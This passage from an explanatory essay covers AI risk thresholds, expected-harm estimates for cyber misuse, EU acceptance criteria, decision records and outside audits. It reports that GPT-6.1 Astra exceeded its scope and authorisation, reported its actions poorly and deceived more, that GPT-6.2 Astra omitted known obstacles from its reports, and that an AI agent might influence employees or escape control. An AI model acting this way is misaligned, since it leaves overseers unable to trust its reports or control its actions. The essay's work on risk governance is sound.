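The baseline for measuring a model's added risk can be fixed or moving. With a moving baseline, if each new model may add up to 10% to the risk that existed just before its release, five models in a row can raise the risk by 61% without breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this, but as years pass it gets harder to estimate what the risk would have been without any of the models.

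"As low as reasonably practicable" comes from British safety law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about a miner's death, that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a feature that links each sentence of a summary to the original record costs £20,000 a year and prevents harm valued at £10,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. The law doesn't set a multiple, but if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the hospital has to buy the feature. Under this rule, a system whose risk is well below every numerical limit can still fail if a cheap improvement is available.

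### A common measure for company thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the thresholds of three AI companies into comparable terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on outcomes, and applies when a model gives attackers enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's two thresholds are based on capability instead. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can do much harder things without human help. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version postponed the decision, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

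The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit. For each type of attack *j*,

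*E*[*H<sub>j</sub>*] = *N<sub>j</sub>* × *P<sub>j</sub>* × *h<sub>j</sub>*

where *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of attempts a year, *P<sub>j</sub>* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h<sub>j</sub>* the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the sum, over all types of attack, of expected harm with AI minus expected harm without it. They then multiply by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. With public access set at 1, the factor is 2 if anyone can download the model, and far below 1 if only vetted customers can use it.

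For large-company ransomware, they start from 50,000 attempts a year at $4 million per success. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed, which gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion. Ten calculations of this kind produce the total for public access:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
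| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with $1 billion, an amount taken from a California law. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the table shows yearly totals.

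Nobody should use these numbers to decide on a release, and Anterola and colleagues warn against it. The starting figure of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, comes from published research, but they chose the other main inputs themselves to illustrate the method. Their estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies include 60% and 8.4%, and using the lower one would cut the ransomware figure from $12 billion to $1.7 billion. The calculation also covers only extra attacks. If existing attackers' success rate rose from 50% to 60% as well, the added harm from large-company ransomware would be $32 billion.

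A more basic problem is that the total barely depends on the ability they propose to test. They want stronger safeguards once a model sometimes completes the 32-step attack. But by their figures, a model that never completed it would still add about $50 billion a year, mostly through phishing and other low-skill crime. They recognise this and defend the trigger separately, by noting that no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

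Unlike the break-even formula, the method also has no term for benefits (*B*). Anterola and colleagues set AI's benefits to cyber defence at zero and say that those benefits need a parallel model. Under a fixed limit on harm, a model that prevents billions of dollars in damage must meet the same standard as one that prevents none.

They offer no figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe any of the three terms in the formula. Existing tests can't make up for the missing data, because none is at once hard enough for current models, accepted by several organisations and broad enough to cover the whole process from planning to release. Models already do very well on tests of planning knowledge, but the main barriers are physical work and practical skill, which few tests measure.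 They propose asking experts how much AI raises the chance of success at those later stages, but nobody has yet published such estimates in the required form.

The proposed threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is that a company's scores on a broad capability index rise at least five times faster than their earlier trend for at least three months. The figure for Mythos Preview was 2.66 times, which is below that threshold but above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy. However, Anthropic's threshold concerns progress over a year and applies only if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

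### The burden of proof

A threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases. To prevent one lucky run from triggering safeguards, Anterola and colleagues would trigger them only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. But with the standard method they name, the lower end is above zero after any success, so one completion in ten attempts is enough.

Errors in the other direction are more worrying. A model that would complete the attack 20% of the time on average has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts. To guard against this, a company would have to show that the rate is low, instead of waiting for evidence that it isn't.

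OpenAI has used both standards for one model. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. In September, *Path to Astra* said the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Acting on the August standard means accepting some false alarms to avoid a dangerous miss, which makes sense when *L* is much larger than the cost of extra precautions.

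OpenAI's formal policy is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the policy generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Two reviewers with different values of *L*/*B* could disagree about whether the same protections are sufficient.

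OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared thresholds for all companies. It favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models reliably. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

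### The EU's acceptance criteria

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how companies that sign the European Union's code should decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. For each risk, a company has to:

1. Define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It may use other criteria for some risks if tiers don't suit them.
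2. Explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable.
3. Add a safety margin when it applies them.
4. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty. A model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin. Suppose a company's limit is a 20% success rate on some dangerous task, and it wants 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. With 100 attempts, it can accept at most 13 successes. With 1,000 attempts, it can accept about 178, or 17.8%. More testing reduces the part of the margin that covers chance variation in the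 results, but not the part that covers poor testing methods or later improvements.

Companies still choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must choose in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance when a release is due. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise describes a standard process in which organisations set their criteria while planning, before they identify or analyse any risks. But a company may still update its framework if it records what changed and why. It also doesn't have to finalise the framework until four weeks after it notifies the European Commission or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever comes first.

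### Several risks at once

The Code requires companies to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk, but its acceptance criteria don't include a method for combining them. If a model has ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing severe harm in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is 9.6%. If all ten harms instead occur whenever one shared safeguard fails, and only then, the chance is 1%, but all ten happen together. A company therefore needs to know how its risks are connected to judge the overall risk.

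The units differ too. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber risk in dollars, biological risk in casualties and automated research as a rate of progress. The Code also allows verbal estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be added up at all.

Reducing one risk can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Restricting a model to a company's own staff removes nearly all the cyber misuse in Anterola and colleagues' table, but those staff are the people who would use it to speed up AI research.

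One approach could be to limit the total risk, for example to a 2% chance of any severe harm in a year, and divide that 2% among the different risks. Developers, regulators and the public would then have to agree on how much to allow for cyberattacks and how much for biological weapons, which is another dispute about weights.

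## Recording the criteria, the weights and the decision

Whoever settles a dispute about weights eventually has to explain the result to people who took no part in the decision. At the hospital, these might include a regulator, a patient whose summary left out an allergy, or the staff who decide in two years whether to renew the contract. They need a record that shows how the hospital chose one of the three models.

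### What a record has to hold

To repeat the hospital's calculation, an outsider needs the scores, the weights and the aggregation rule. If the hospital published only the models' scores and its decision to buy Model B, a reader couldn't tell whose preferences had counted, because B wins under weighted scoring with 36% of the possible weights. Publishing the weights as well wouldn't be enough, because with the same three sets of weights, B wins a majority vote but C wins if the hospital averages the weights. To judge whether the decision was sound, the outsider also needs to know how the hospital measured each criterion, how uncertain the scores are and who disagreed.

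A short record of the purchase might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy Model B to summarise patient records |
| Candidates | Models A, B and C, in the versions of 2 March |
| Accuracy | Share of 1,000 summaries with no error or serious omission: A 90, B 70, C 60 |
| Consistency | Share of 1,000 records for which two runs give the same facts: A 50, B 80, C 60 |
| Simplicity | Share of 1,000 sentences that staff can trace to their source within a minute: A 40, B 60, C 95 |
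| Uncertainty | 95% margin of error of at most ±3.1 points on any score |
| Weights for accuracy, consistency and simplicity, on scales from 0 to 100 | Doctor 0.7, 0.2, 0.1; records manager 0.3, 0.5, 0.2; auditor 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote on each pair of models, with each person voting by their own weighted total; agreed on 20 February, before testing |
| Result | B beats A and C by two votes to one |
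| Sensitivity | B still wins if every score is wrong by its full margin in the other models' favour; averaging the weights would pick C by half a point |
| Dissent | The auditor prefers C and expects staff to struggle to trace B's errors |
| Decided by | The three reviewers, by vote; the medical director signed on 30 March |
| Reopen if | B's consistency falls below 68, A's simplicity reaches 64, or a faulty summary harms a patient |

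The first two conditions for reopening the decision come from the sensitivity analysis. The records manager's score for B is 33 points for accuracy and simplicity plus half of B's consistency score. Her score for C is 67. If B's consistency fell below 68, she would switch to C, and C would win the vote. If the supplier raised A's simplicity from 40 to 64, the auditor would prefer A to B, and the three votes would form a cycle. Anyone can check whether these conditions have been met, so they are more useful than a promise to review the purchase "if circumstances change".

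The versions matter because a supplier can update a model after the tests, so that the scores describe a model the hospital no longer uses. Lee and colleagues propose software to track such changes in safety cases. A "builder" would update the case after each round of design or testing, a "validator" would help a government body or accredited outsider check it, and a "registry" would store the approved versions so that overseers could trace what had changed.

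### Fixing the rule before the results

Once the scores are known, it is hard to tell whether someone supports a rule on its merits or because of the model it favours, and a later explanation could not fully remove that doubt. The date in the record, 20 February, addresses that doubt by showing that the rule was chosen before anyone knew which rule would help whom.

The same applies to measures. Suppose a supplier runs five independent tests, each of which a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier can choose which test counts after seeing the results, the bad model has a 23% chance of being reported as a pass. A reader who sees only the test it passed would put that chance at 5%.

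Some later changes are legitimate, most clearly the correction of a faulty measurement. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra system card that it had corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had configured the earlier tests wrongly. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A dated log lets readers find out which figures changed and why.

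Wording needs to be recorded as carefully as numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on a later OpenAI system card, reports that on launch day OpenAI softened a passage about AI self-improvement from, in effect, "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". The commentary treats the edit as minor, but people quoting different versions could give quite different accounts of what OpenAI expects.

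A stakeholder who changes her weights after seeing the results is harder to judge. The doctor might read some of Model A's summaries, realise how much its inconsistency bothers her and lower her weight for accuracy from 0.7 to 0.56. She would have learned something real about what she values, but the change would also switch her vote from A to B. The hospital can accept the change if it records both sets of weights and reports the result under each. Here B wins under both sets, so nobody needs to establish her motives.

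### Questions, options and criteria

In 1991 Allan MacLean and colleagues proposed that designers of computer interfaces write down each question they face, the options for answering it and the criteria for choosing among them, and mark which criteria favour which options. Someone who later wants to change the design can then see which options the designers rejected and why.

*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) adapts the scheme for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens. Most DAOs put one proposal to a yes-or-no vote and publish the totals. If members reject a funding request, the applicant can't tell whether they disliked the idea, the plan, the budget or the timing. Under the proposed scheme, members would rate each option against each criterion, and the organisation would combine the ratings using weights. The applicant might then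 learn that the project scored well on expected return but badly on security.

This would partly suit the hospital's purchase. The question is which model to buy, the options are A, B and C, and the ratings would show that B is the most consistent. But a single set of agreed weights would hide the dispute between the doctor, the records manager and the auditor, so the hospital would have to record separate weights for each of them.

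Jansen and Verdot also suggest detecting manipulation statistically, for example by looking for outliers among the ratings. This could catch a voter who rates everything to favour a friend's project, but it would also flag someone like the nurse with the translated notes, who had a good reason for her high estimate. An organisation should therefore ask voters to explain outlying ratings before discounting them.

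In the last stage of the plan, AI agents would make the decisions, with full reports of how they reached them. Such a report could make a decision easy to trace, but it wouldn't show that the members accept the weights the agents used.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that developers would publish with a trained model. A card covers what the model is for, how the developers tested it and how well it performed, including separate results for different groups of people. A hospital could copy some of this into its own record. But developers write the card for users in general, so it has no place for one hospital's weights or decision.

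System cards are closer to decision records because a company publishes one when it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 70 pages on subjects such as health advice, deception and resistance to misuse before it reaches the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. It includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess a capability level from "additional informational assessments". This is good practice because readers would otherwise have to guess which of the many results affected the decision.

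According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Someone reconstructing that decision would need to know both how OpenAI judged the model dangerous and how it judged the protections sufficient.

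Outside evaluators can also disagree with the company. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. OpenAI rated the model High for biology, one level below Critical. Because the evaluators' findings are public, a reader can see that the evidence was mixed, but to check the rating, the reader would also have to know how much OpenAI relied on each set of tests.

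### Recording what the decision-maker understands

Someone can sign a complete record without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this is becoming more likely because companies make release decisions under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they propose two documents to go with a decision.

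The first, the Understanding Basis, is a safety case with extra analyses. The experts who write it have to show that the argument is coherent, is supported by evidence, and agrees with what people know in related fields or explains why it differs. They also list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but close enough to be useful. For example, the assumption that every omission is equally serious is false. It may be good enough for comparing two summary models, but not for deciding whether a model can be trusted with allergies. The writers also look for cases that are coherent only because someone left out awkward facts or played down experts' dissent.

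The second document is the Personal Understanding Statement, in which the person who decides claims to understand enough to make this decision. The claim covers four things, which at the hospital might lead to these questions:

| What the decision-maker has to understand | Question for the medical director |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why does the evidence support the claim that Model B is safe enough? |
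| The system in its context | What does B do, and who checks its summaries? |
| The decision | What exactly is the hospital approving, and what happens if that is a mistake? |
| The choice of decision | Why choose among three models instead of keeping handwritten summaries? |

A director has to pass the fourth however well she answers the first three, because she may still be deciding the wrong question. For each of the four, she has to show that she can reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would change if the facts did, challenge it and revise it. For example, she might have to predict what would happen to the vote if A's simplicity rose to 64, defend the case without automated help, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

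No director can understand every detail, so Barrett and colleagues let her rely on other people if she knows what their work contributes and can justify trusting them. She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand, and notes for each entry whether the decision depends on it. She can leave a gap if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise she has to fill it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

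A team of four, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, tested the approach for 12 weeks. In the first trial, they played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, so the team tried to build on DeepMind's published safety case for that model. This didn't work well because DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume good oversight, and because the outside reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

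The team couldn't make a case for deploying the agent as RobotCorp had first proposed, so it widened the system under review to include the process of developing and checking software, and added controls. It also narrowed the decision. RobotCorp would now decide only whether to invest in more controls and evidence, and would leave deployment for later. It was legitimate to change the question after seeing the evidence because the team dropped a claim it couldn't support instead of lowering the standard to make it pass.

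Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders also exposed gaps. For instance, the team had not considered that an AI agent might influence employees or help an outsider access the company's systems.

The second trial was a stress test on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the stakes and uncertainty are far greater. The team only sketched the two documents. It found that the case had to concern a general category of AI systems instead of one system, and rely more on theory and indirect evidence. The sketch helped identify less well-supported parts of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

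Nobody has yet taken the tests designed for decision-makers. The trials show that people can write the documents, but not that the tests can distinguish a director who understands a case from one who has memorised the answers. Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves. This is encouraging, but it is the team's own account, and nobody compared the method with an ordinary review.

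Deference may be the hardest part to apply in a large company. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not say what the executive would have to show to justify trusting the whole chain.

### What the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users what it had done. The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on "model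 laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard.

These accounts name four criteria (scope, honest reporting, deception and persistence) and report whether the model did well or badly on each, but they give no scores, test versions or cutoffs. They also don't make clear how OpenAI combined the criteria to reach a decision. A "bar" suggests a minimum requirement, and no gain in persistence could make up for missing it. But Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, which suggests that a larger gain might have been enough. Both could be true if OpenAI trades the criteria off while it trains a model and applies a minimum when it decides on release.

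Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI's measure of laziness counts a model that stops to ask for permission as having given up, it penalises the behaviour that the scope criterion rewards.

OpenAI later published results for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The evaluations include whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceptive interactions with users. Comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, with the cutoffs OpenAI applied, would show where that model fell short and by how much.

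Recorded criteria and weights would also help readers judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have given it less weight. Press reports about one model and a system card for the other are not enough to tell which.

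### Who decides

OpenAI made both decisions itself, though outside evaluators contributed evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments and companies are now trying to add outside checks, most of which would let an auditor inspect and report but not block a release.

*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work before the standards are final, so it matters which version of the standards an audit report refers to.

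State laws go further. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026, describes three of them:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares third-party auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to accounting firms. The comparison suggests that a company with lenient thresholds could pass an audit as long as it applied them faithfully. An accountant can confirm that a company followed its accounting rules without endorsing its business strategy, and a safety auditor could likewise confirm that a company applied its thresholds without endorsing them.

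Congress has not passed any of the several proposals before it. Anthropic's draft bill would separate the roles more clearly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review the largest developers regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Only the department could then ask a federal judge to halt a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would set these limits before any particular model was judged. But they would exclude many harms that other stakeholders care about, and the bill would override some state laws.

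The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objects that testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She also co-wrote a paper warning that companies may capture their evaluators, and that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The second warning concerns the choice of criteria. An evaluator assigned to assess only cyberattacks and biological weapons has no reason to test whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, so its report could be favourable even though no one tested for fairness.

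Companies and evaluators will also disagree about what to publish. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes letting companies correct errors and ask to withhold details that would help attackers, but not change an evaluator's technical conclusions. If an independent reviewer agreed to withhold something, the public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion and the reason for the omission, and note that the two sides disagreed. The hospital's record similarly includes the auditor's objection next to the decision that overruled her.
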